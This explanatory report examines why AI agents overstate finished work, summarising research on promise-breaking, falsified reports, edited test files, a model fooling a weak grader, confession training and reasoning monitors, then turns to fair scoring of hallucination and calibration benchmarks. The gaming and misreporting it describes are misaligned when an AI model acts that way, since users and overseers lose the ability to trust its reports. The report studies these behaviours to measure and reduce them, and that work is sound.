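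Agents could also overstate what they finished without a flawed reward. An agent may lose track of what it did during a long job, or it may imitate people, who often write "all done" and seldom list what they skipped. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that models may learn some deception from pretraining text and some from reinforcement learning, where tricking a fallible grader can earn a high reward.

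| Explanation | Where overclaiming should be most common | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Graders reward the report | Work that graders can't easily check | Graders who check the work |
| The report and the work never came apart in training | Tasks unlike those in training | Training tasks where they do come apart |
| The agent loses track | Long jobs, with the record far back in the context | Better memory, or a prompt to check the record |
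| The agent imitates human reports | Wherever people write such reports, even before reinforcement learning | Better examples of reports |

More than one of these could be true of the same agent.

### Changing what a model believes about graders

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes graders reward. They used checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from different points in the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities, and the checkpoints had received no safety training.

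To change a checkpoint's beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, written as if the intended belief were true. The documents described what graders and others preferred but never how an AI model behaved, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognised the test and acted on what it thought the evaluator wanted.

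Each comparison used two copies of the same checkpoint. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the documents for the other, the two preferences were reversed. Naming a second authority matters because a model that learns only what graders like may infer that users and developers like it too.

The copies then did a coding task in which the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool but can't complete the task without it. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise in about 300 runs per copy.

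| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The 87% and 9% are promise-breaking rates for two fine-tuned copies of the same late checkpoint, so they don't mean that promise-breaking rose from 9% to 87% during training. Before the fine-tuning, that checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Only the documents saying that graders reward honesty changed its behaviour much, making it far more honest. During the run, the gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

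The result held up on a second task, in which the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Could the late checkpoint just be more impressionable?

A later checkpoint might respond more strongly to any invented document. To check this, Højmark and colleagues ran a larger experiment on harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. They set four authorities against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU regulations. For each habit, they measured

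$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here $p$ is how often the model shows the habit when the documents say the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers the opposite, and $q$ is how often it shows the habit when they say the reverse. The formula uses logarithms because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. By the same formula, the gap in promise-breaking is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

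Højmark and colleagues averaged the gap in coding habits over 14 tests at each of four checkpoints. The average gap grew during training in every pair that included the grader but changed comparatively little in the other pairs, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to documents about authorities. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two.

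The researchers also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each copy was trained to please. It was least reliable for the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers then tried the method on two models that outside researchers had trained on coding tasks until the models cheated by editing the test files. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

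This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects graders to reward. Forgetfulness and imitation of human reports wouldn't explain that. But the experiment can't separate the two training explanations. A model could learn to follow its graders whether they reward false reports or grade everything correctly, because doing so scores well in both cases.

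The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Breaking a promise to finish a job is different from claiming to have finished an incomplete one, but it is close enough to be worrying, particularly since the paper includes a run in which the agent broke its promise and then didn't tell the user.

### Overselling work that is hard to check

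Ryan Greenblatt reports in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that the agents he used frequently skipped parts of the work and then said they had finished. He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large, difficult tasks that no simple program could check.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, and Greenblatt had to ask before it admitted that it hadn't done the conversion.

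He calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that an agent pursues the appearance of having done well, sometimes at the expense of other aims. He suspects it is a jumble of learned habits, not a deliberate plan to deceive. He guesses that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded agents for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. The parts that Opus 4.5 skipped were typically the harder ones, and ones that a program couldn't easily check.

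That pattern fits the first explanation, but it also fits the second, because hard-to-check tasks are probably also the least like training tasks. Greenblatt isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if developers fixed the incentives in all their current training tasks.

His account has no control group, and he points out that he pushes agents harder than most users do. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less but is also less competent on loosely specified tasks. Commenters on the post mostly added similar cases. One said that agents in AI Village, a public experiment, cheated in a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as completed. Another expected to find plenty of cheating in automated safety research, alongside real progress.

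### Do agents lose track of what they did?

Greenblatt's experience counts against the idea that agents overstate their work simply because they forget. When he asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said straight away that it hadn't. In OverclaimBench, too, the commercial models could fit all the files in their context windows, yet most of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

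However, asking an agent whether it finished may hint that it didn't. Greenblatt mentions that asking an agent to look for issues sometimes led it to assume there was one. Asking the same question after jobs the agent had completed would show whether it answers "no" because of the record or just because of the question.

The timing is also ambiguous. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context. Opus 4.6 has a context window five times as large, at a million tokens, and its problems tended to start at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Losing track in long jobs could produce this pattern, but so could training that penalised long runs or cut them off. Forgetting may well contribute, but it can't easily explain why an agent says it has read all 240 files when it has opened only one.

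### Rewarding agents for admitting failure

If agents overclaim because training never rewarded them for admitting failure, developers can create tasks that do. For GPT-5, OpenAI built training tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks lacked network access or were far too large. In other tasks, the tools returned errors, or the user asked about an image that wasn't there. Because OpenAI had made the tasks impossible, it knew that any claim of success was false, and the grader didn't need to judge difficult work.

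The table compares gpt-5-thinking, the version trained to reason before answering, with the earlier reasoning model o3. The last row is calculated from the published abstention rates.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses in coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
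| Failure to abstain in AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% |

OpenAI also used a monitor to read the models' reasoning in conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

These are large drops, but o3 and gpt-5-thinking differ in many ways besides this training. The three biggest improvements were also on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, and the improvement there was much smaller. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 still usually failed to report a missing download tool.

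Højmark and colleagues' work suggests one reason the benefit might not carry over. A model that follows what graders reward could learn to make admissions only on the kinds of task where graders reward them, and keep overclaiming elsewhere. The GPT-5 results are consistent with this, but also with ordinary training that covered too few situations.

### A separate reward for confessing

An agent that admits in its answer that it cheated usually loses the reward for that answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that avoids this. After answering, the model is prompted for a "confession" that lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps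 any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hacking tests, breaking instructions and hallucinating. On average, the model misbehaved and didn't confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it didn't confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 22% if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, and less than 6% if it misbehaved in 80%.

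The model might learn to fool the confession grader as well as the answer grader. To test this, OpenAI used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. Some tasks asked for sentences with an exact number of words, which the weak grader counted badly. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and its score from the weak grader rose while its true accuracy fell. Yet its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training they reported nearly all its failures.

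Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happens because the truth is easier to prove than a lie. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly, a 50% chance of tricking the tests, and a 50% chance of tricking the confession grader. To complete the example, suppose also that the grader accepts an honest confession 90% of the time (an invented figure) and that each success earns 1 point.

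| What the agent does | Expected reward for the answer | Expected reward for the confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem and reports honestly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and confesses | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

When models are trained to confess, they earn more reward for admitting that they cheated than for denying it, but cheating still earns more than an honest attempt. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Someone who reads only the main report would still see the false claim.

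In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that confession training helped mainly when the model had misbehaved. After training, the model more often reported clearly that it had failed an objective, and less often expressed uncertainty about whether it had misbehaved. Results got worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose. There, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out why.

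Confessions seem well suited to revealing that an agent didn't read a file, because the agent can point to the log and a grader can check it quickly. They are probably weaker when the agent doesn't recognise its mistake, which is when most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests occurred. They may also be weaker when the agent falsely says that everything is fine, since the grader then has to search the whole job for a problem.

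### Graders that see the full record

The most direct way to fix a grader that rewards unsupported reports is to show it what the agent did. The evidence for this comes mostly from monitoring. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), monitors that could read the model's reasoning, or the whole record, detected problems substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs.

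However, a monitor sometimes had to read the final response as well as the reasoning to catch an overstatement. When tools failed or coding tasks were impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning sometimes included plans to disclose the failure, but its final response presented unverified work as completed. These tests measured detection, so they don't show how much honesty would improve if such a monitor supplied the reward in training.

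Greenblatt had separate AI agents review other agents' work and found that confident write-ups sometimes persuaded them that a failed project had succeeded, even though they had access to the work itself. The reviewers did better when he told them not to trust the write-ups and told them which kind of cheating to look for. A combination of prompts and reviews, tailored to the problem, fixed about 80% of one issue and 50% of another. The reviewers' judgement also seemed to get somewhat worse when the system used regular reviews to steer the project. Training could make this problem worse, because it would optimise agents against their graders much harder.

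He also tried making agents declare that they had completed a checklist before they could stop, but the declarations were sometimes false. A program's count of opened files would be harder to fake, but rewarding that count alone could teach agents to read only one line of each file.

### False completion claims in later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on representative ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.5 had higher rates of deceptive behaviour than GPT-5.4 Thinking in some cases and lower rates in others. In coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more, nearly always in minor ways. One behaviour that increased was treating existing work as its own.

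OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 by having each model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, then labelling the replies automatically. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented the completion of work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. These estimates are rough. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and didn't correct for testing many categories at once. The rates simulated this way for GPT-5.5 also typically differed from its real rates by a factor of 1.5, although comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error.

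As a coding agent inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the more common, less severe problems. In one case, the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only assigned the known answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company mentions changes to its pretraining data and to its grading during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI classes most overclaiming as low severity, so this figure provides little evidence about false completion claims. OpenAI also warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't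 establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models. In an older, related result, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, according to Greenblatt. That rate was similar to that of earlier models, even though Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released.

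Remedies for overclaiming can work even if later models still overclaim. Suppose an agent and its successor each overclaim on 30% of their jobs, but the successor has had extra honesty training and is given much longer jobs. If it would have overclaimed on 60% of those jobs without the training, the training has halved the rate. Greenblatt expects misbehaviour to be most common near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves with each release. A developer's fixed set of tests can therefore show steady improvement while people who keep giving agents harder work notice little change.

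## How can these tendencies be compared fairly across systems?

Most published scores combine how many questions a model can answer correctly with how readily it acknowledges uncertainty, so the ranking of two models can reverse when the scoring formula changes, and no single score is enough to determine which is better. A fair comparison uses several measures on the same questions and, for agents, checks their reports against a record of the work.

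### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built the AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure both knowledge and caution. It has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. The researchers admit that this could favour OpenAI's models. The tested models get no documents or tools. The researchers tell them to give just the answer, or to make clear that they don't know it, because admitting this is better than getting it wrong.

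A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares each reply with a reference answer and picks one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main scores are

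$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is the penalty score from earlier with a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly among those it didn't get right, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of its answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 update, keeps the formula for the hallucination rate and calls the index the "Net Score".

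### Two models that swap places

Suppose we ask two models the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and 240 wrong, and abstains on 160. Model B gets 100 right and 180 wrong, and abstains on 720.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 60% | 10% | A |
| Wrong, of all questions | 24% | 18% | B |
| Wrong, of attempted questions | 29% | 64% | A |
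| Hallucination rate | 60% | 20% | B |
| Index | 36 | −8 | A |
| Average score with a penalty of 9 | −1.56 | −1.52 | B |

B's low hallucination rate does reflect a real tendency to guess less on questions it can't answer correctly. Suppose A also got right the 100 questions that B got right. That leaves 400 questions that neither model got right. A answered 240 of these wrongly (60%), and B answered at most 180 wrongly (45%). But when B does give an answer, it is wrong almost two times in three.

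The hallucination rate is also easy to lower without improving the system. If a coin toss removed half of A's answers, A would have 300 right, 120 wrong and 580 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would drop to 17%, below B's, but its remaining answers would be wrong just as often as before. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection against a simpler hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly. AA-Omniscience's formula has the further flaw that withholding correct answers lowers the rate. If A abstained on 100 of the questions it had answered correctly and kept all its errors, its rate would fall from 60% to 48%.

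The index doesn't have that flaw, since a model that withholds a correct answer misses a point it would have earned. However, a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues note that no real model came close to abstaining on everything, as the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

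The choice of penalty also matters, and as Kalai and colleagues point out, a 50% threshold won't suit every use. In the example, A scores higher than B until the penalty reaches about 8.3. Beyond that B scores higher, but by then both models score lower than if they had never answered.

Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in a general ranking of models, but no longer uses the index there. *Intelligence Benchmarking* states that accuracy counts for 10% of that ranking and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. A would earn 6 + 2 = 8 points and B would earn 1 + 4 = 5. A model that always abstained would also earn 5, so B would get no net credit for its correct answers.

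### Measures that use stated confidence

The scores above depend only on whether the model answers and whether it is right. If a model also gives a confidence for each answer, it can be scored on calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC. The table shows these measures for three imaginary models that each get seven of ten questions right. The last column shows what happens if an operator keeps only the seven answers with the highest confidence, breaking ties at random.

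| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Errors among the top seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 60% on five (three right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 26% |
| 99% on the seven right answers, 98% on the three wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0% |

Calibration error is the same for the first two models. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and result, is slightly better for the second, whose confidences give some indication of which answers to check. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so the third model gets a perfect score. That model would work very well for an operator who withheld every answer below 98.5%, but it would mislead a person who read "98% sure" next to a wrong answer.

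Calibration error and the Brier score share a bigger problem when the models differ in accuracy. Suppose two models give every answer 95% confidence. If one gets 90% right, its calibration error is 0.05 and its Brier score 0.09. If the other gets 50% right, both figures are 0.45. Neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, but the more accurate model looks far better calibrated. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found this pattern across widely used model families, with a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy and the size of the calibration score, and argues for controlling for accuracy before comparing models. If we compared the two models in the example on sets of questions where each got half right, their scores would be the same.

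A model can have low calibration error and still give many false answers. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy and describes it as indicative of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could answer every question wrongly with 0% confidence and have no calibration error. A model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would have the largest possible calibration error.

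### Comparing models at the same answer rate

Zhang and colleagues use an example to explain why a fair comparison has to hold the answer rate fixed. One model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has fewer errors (0.05% of all questions against 8%), and the second has more correct answers (72% against 4.95%). Neither comparison shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

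The remedy is to rank each model's answers by confidence and let in more and more of them. At each answer rate $c$, the evaluator records $r(c)$, the share of the given answers that are wrong. The result is a curve, and the area under it,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc ,$$

sums it up in one number, where lower is better. A model that decides for itself when to abstain gives only one point, so the evaluator compares it with the other model's curve at that point.

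Models A and B can be compared this way even without their confidences. B answers 280 questions (28%) and gets 180 wrong. If 280 of A's answers were chosen at random, about 80 would be wrong, and choosing them with any useful confidence signal would reduce that number. A is clearly the better choice for a user who needs 280 answers, whatever the models' hallucination rates.

The whole curve is more informative than its area, which averages over answer rates that perhaps nobody wants. A hospital that tolerates 1% errors needs to know how many questions the model can answer at that level, which the area doesn't show. A lower curve can also come from better answers instead of better abstention, as Zhang and colleagues' decomposition showed.

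### Prompts, effort and confidence signals

A benchmark's prompt can affect a model's caution more than any difference between models does. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four openly available models with three to eight billion parameters. The prompt told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right, and on average they abstained on 20% of the questions. Moon then added one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", and the average rose to 91%.

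With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, so the 91% abstention rate did not come from following the threshold. A rate that high had little room to rise, but other models that abstained on 38–66% of the questions with that line barely changed either. An evaluator who measured only how often these models abstained would mostly be measuring the effect of the wording.

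Stating the penalty in the prompt can also change how the leading models rank. In Kalai and colleagues' test with a penalty of 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5, and GPT-5 higher than Grok 4, when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. When it did, the order was reversed. Both rankings are legitimate, but the first measures default behaviour and the second measures how well a model adapts to the penalty. AA-Omniscience doesn't cleanly measure either, because the model is told that a wrong answer is worse than none but not how much worse.

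Evaluators also have to choose a reasoning effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its general ranking at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64, 65 and 67 at its three highest settings, so the effect may be much smaller on that test, at least near the top of the range. Matching the names of the settings isn't enough, because one company's "high" may use far more computation than another's.

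To compare calibration, the evaluator also has to choose between the confidence a model states and its internal probabilities. Comparing one model's stated confidence with another's internal probabilities would be meaningless, and even internal probabilities depend on how they are measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) measures the probability of the same answer in different contexts, such as after the word "Guess:", to test whether the context changes whether stated confidence or internal probability looks better.

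### Refusals, hedges and grading errors

AA-Omniscience's grader marks a question as not attempted if the response admits ignorance, refuses to answer, or is empty. A strict safety policy on medical questions or a server that drops requests would therefore lower a model's hallucination rate, just as admitting ignorance does.

Hedged answers are even harder to grade. The grading prompt includes a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply begins with an admission of not knowing, then names Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. Ginet is correct, but the prompt instructs the grader to count the reply as an abstention. The prompt's rules on numbers are also slightly inconsistent. They accept 100.2 million when the reference answer is 100 million, but give only partial credit for 28.1 million when it is 28 million.

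Even small grading errors can distort a comparison, because they often fall unevenly across models. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined exact matching, which accepts an answer only if its text matches the reference. Exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, often because they were paraphrased, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. These errors favored whichever confidence method had assigned the rejected answers the lowest confidence, and they changed which of two methods looked better. A looser match rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. If a language model does the grading, its verdicts can vary from run to run. Averaging several runs reduces that variation but doesn't correct any consistent bias.

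Moon had the same problem counting abstentions. A language model graded each reply by its content, while a simple program searched the first sentence for an explicit abstention. For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of the replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%. The grader was more accurate in a check against hand-reviewed labels for 240 replies from across the study, agreeing with 97.1% of the labels, compared with 83.8% for the program.

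### What changes for agents

The hallucination rate's denominator problem also arises when evaluators measure misleading reports as a share of unfinished jobs. Suppose a strong agent finishes 80 of 100 reviews and misreports 12 of the other 20 (60%), while a weaker agent finishes 40 and misreports 24 of the other 60 (40%). The strong agent looks less honest, but it produced half as many misleading reports, and the 20 reviews it didn't finish were probably the hardest. Comparing the two agents on the reviews that both left unfinished would be fairer. In OverclaimBench, requiring delegation similarly raised the misleading share of unfinished reviews but reduced the total number of misleading reports.

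An agent's behavior also depends on the software around its model, which determines what tools the model has, how much of the record it can still see and whether anything prompts it to check its work. Artificial Analysis runs several of its agent tests in its own software, called Stirrup, which isolates the model's contribution. OverclaimBench ran the commercial models in their developers' software, which is closer to what customers use but can't separate the model from the product. Testing the same models both ways would show how much difference the software makes.

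To detect an overclaim, a judge needs both the agent's report and a record of what the agent did, so checking the work alone isn't enough. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, an Artificial Analysis test, grades agents on the final state of a set of databases, which is good evidence of what an agent did but doesn't show what it told the user. In Harvey LAB-AA, another Artificial Analysis test, three judges grade legal documents, and a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

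### A protocol for a fairer comparison

The following steps deal with most of these problems, though they won't make every comparison clean.

1. Give every system the same questions, instructions and tools, test more than one effort setting, and publish the cost of each. Keep most of the questions private, because developers could train on published ones. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models, so there was little sign of this at the time.

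2. Ask each question first without a scoring rule, then with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, changing nothing else in the prompt. The first run shows what ordinary users get. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) took this approach with products that look up documents before answering: it applied a penalty of 4 afterwards, without telling the products. The other runs show whether caution follows the stakes. The evaluator should look at single questions as well as totals, because a model with stable beliefs would never decline a question at a low penalty and answer it at a high one. Without the added line about abstaining, Moon's models made inconsistent decisions of this kind on between 1.4% and 40.1% of the questions.

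3. Use the run with no penalty, where the model should always guess, to estimate which questions it can answer. Then report two figures: how often it gives a wrong answer when it can't answer correctly, and how often it stays silent when it can. Repeat the run a few times, since a lucky guess looks like knowledge.

4. Publish the error rate at several answer rates, or the whole curve. Choose any confidence threshold on separate questions that resemble the real task. When Moon fitted confidence scores on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to a set about less well-known subjects, the result was worse than never answering.

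5. Count abstentions, refusals, hedged answers and empty replies separately, and have people check a sample of the grades for every model. A grader can be accurate on average and still be unfair to one model's style.

6. For agents, log every file opened and every change made, and compare the report with that log. The log answers what the agent did without relying on the agent or on a judge's impression. Group the jobs by difficulty, and publish misleading reports both as a share of unfinished jobs and as a share of all jobs.

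7. Put an uncertainty interval on the difference between systems, using the same questions for both. Evaluators can do this by redrawing the questions at random a few thousand times and recording how much the difference varies.

Kalai and colleagues' totals for SimpleQA allow a rough version of the third step. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini got similar shares of the questions right. When free to abstain, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to about 27% of the questions it couldn't answer, and o4-mini to about 96%. GPT-5-mini also withheld roughly a quarter of the answers it could have got right, while o4-mini withheld almost none. These figures depend on the assumption that each model would have given the same answers in both runs. They still describe the difference between the models much better than accuracy does, and they measure what GPT-5-mini loses by being cautious.

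A model that abstains often can leave many answerable questions unanswered. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice science questions, some of which had no correct option. ChatGPT Astra got 54% of its attempted answers right, compared with 29% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, but it also abstained on 63% of the questions that did have a correct option. How much a model's accuracy improves when it can abstain can also vary by subject. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), one model got 22% of a set of AA-Omniscience questions right when it had to answer, and 45% of those it chose to answer. On hard mathematics, the same figures were 13% and 15%.

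The last step would rule out many rankings that people now draw from small tests. In OverclaimBench, 59% of Claude Opus 5's incomplete reviews were misleading, as were 65% of GLM-5.3's. Each figure is based on about 60 reviews, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and the true margin is probably wider because the reviews come from only five scenarios. For a model like A, even 3,000 questions leave a margin of about 3 points on the AA-Omniscience index. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times for some models and found very little variation between runs, but this doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different set of questions.

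Developers' own figures can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and later changed it. A spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. Variation of that size would be nearly as large as the 4.2% rate itself.

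### Should developers report calibration as standard?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued in September 2026 that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, that leaderboards should add a column for it, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a flaw. They looked at the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI had reported calibration for GPT-4. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

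The best argument offered for measuring how well models' confidence matches their accuracy is that it requires only a confidence level and a right-or-wrong grade for each answer. Most benchmarks already produce the grade. Researchers also rely on models' confidence when they use models as graders or to produce training data, usually without checking whether that confidence is reliable.

The computing cost is modest for a large developer. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their experiment with four models, which covered several penalties and multiple answers per question. The cost would be a greater burden for a university group with dozens of benchmarks. Open-ended answers are a harder obstacle because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge, nobody has settled how to score them. A model's stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt used to elicit it.

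A more serious problem is that developers could train models to improve a flawed score. A column of calibration errors would partly repeat the accuracy column, and a developer could bring its model's calibration error close to zero by training the model to give its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) describes a model that got 8 of 12 facts right and reported confidence near 100 for all of them. The test deducts points for such flat confidence, and the paper leaves some scoring details out of the main text to make the test harder to train against. That works for a small research test, but a public leaderboard can't easily keep its rules secret.

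On balance, the proposal is worth adopting for questions with short answers if developers publish more than the calibration error. Most usefully, they could release the confidence and grade for every question, along with the prompt used to elicit the confidence. Anyone could then calculate the Brier score, AUROC and error at a chosen answer rate, and compare models at equal accuracy. For agents, a better column would be the share of tasks reported as finished that the log shows were unfinished.

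## Do the differences come from training or from model size?

Training seems to affect how readily a model guesses and how sure it sounds more than size does. In a comparison of six open models before and after post-training, post-training made all six worse calibrated. The larger model in each family was about as confident as the smaller one, but right more often. Size still matters a lot to users, because larger models know more and so need to guess less often.

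### What each comparison can show

The available evidence varies in how many things change at once.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One base model trained with different rewards | The effect of the reward | Whether the effect holds at other sizes |
| One model before and after post-training | The effect of post-training as a whole | Which stage or reward was responsible |
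| Several sizes from one family | The effect of size, if the developer trained them alike | Whether the developer did, since small models often learn partly from a larger one's outputs |
| Models from different developers | That the models differ | Almost everything about why |

Tan and colleagues' experiments, which changed only the reward, are the best evidence that a training objective can change stated confidence. But their models all had about two to four billion parameters, so we have to use weaker comparisons to judge whether the reward matters more than size.

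### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed that the base model was well calibrated and that post-training made it noticeably less so. Together, the results suggested that larger size improves calibration and post-training reduces it.

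A 2024 study in *Nature* found that earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. But the newer models were usually both larger and more heavily post-trained, so the trend alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

### Six models before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They used MMLU exam questions and measured confidence as the probability the model gave to each answer letter. The last column below estimates average confidence by adding the calibration error to the accuracy. This estimate equals the actual average if the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, and is slightly too high otherwise.

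| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Accuracy, post-trained | Average confidence, post-trained (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 69% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 73% | 97% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 83% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 58% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 74% | 99% |

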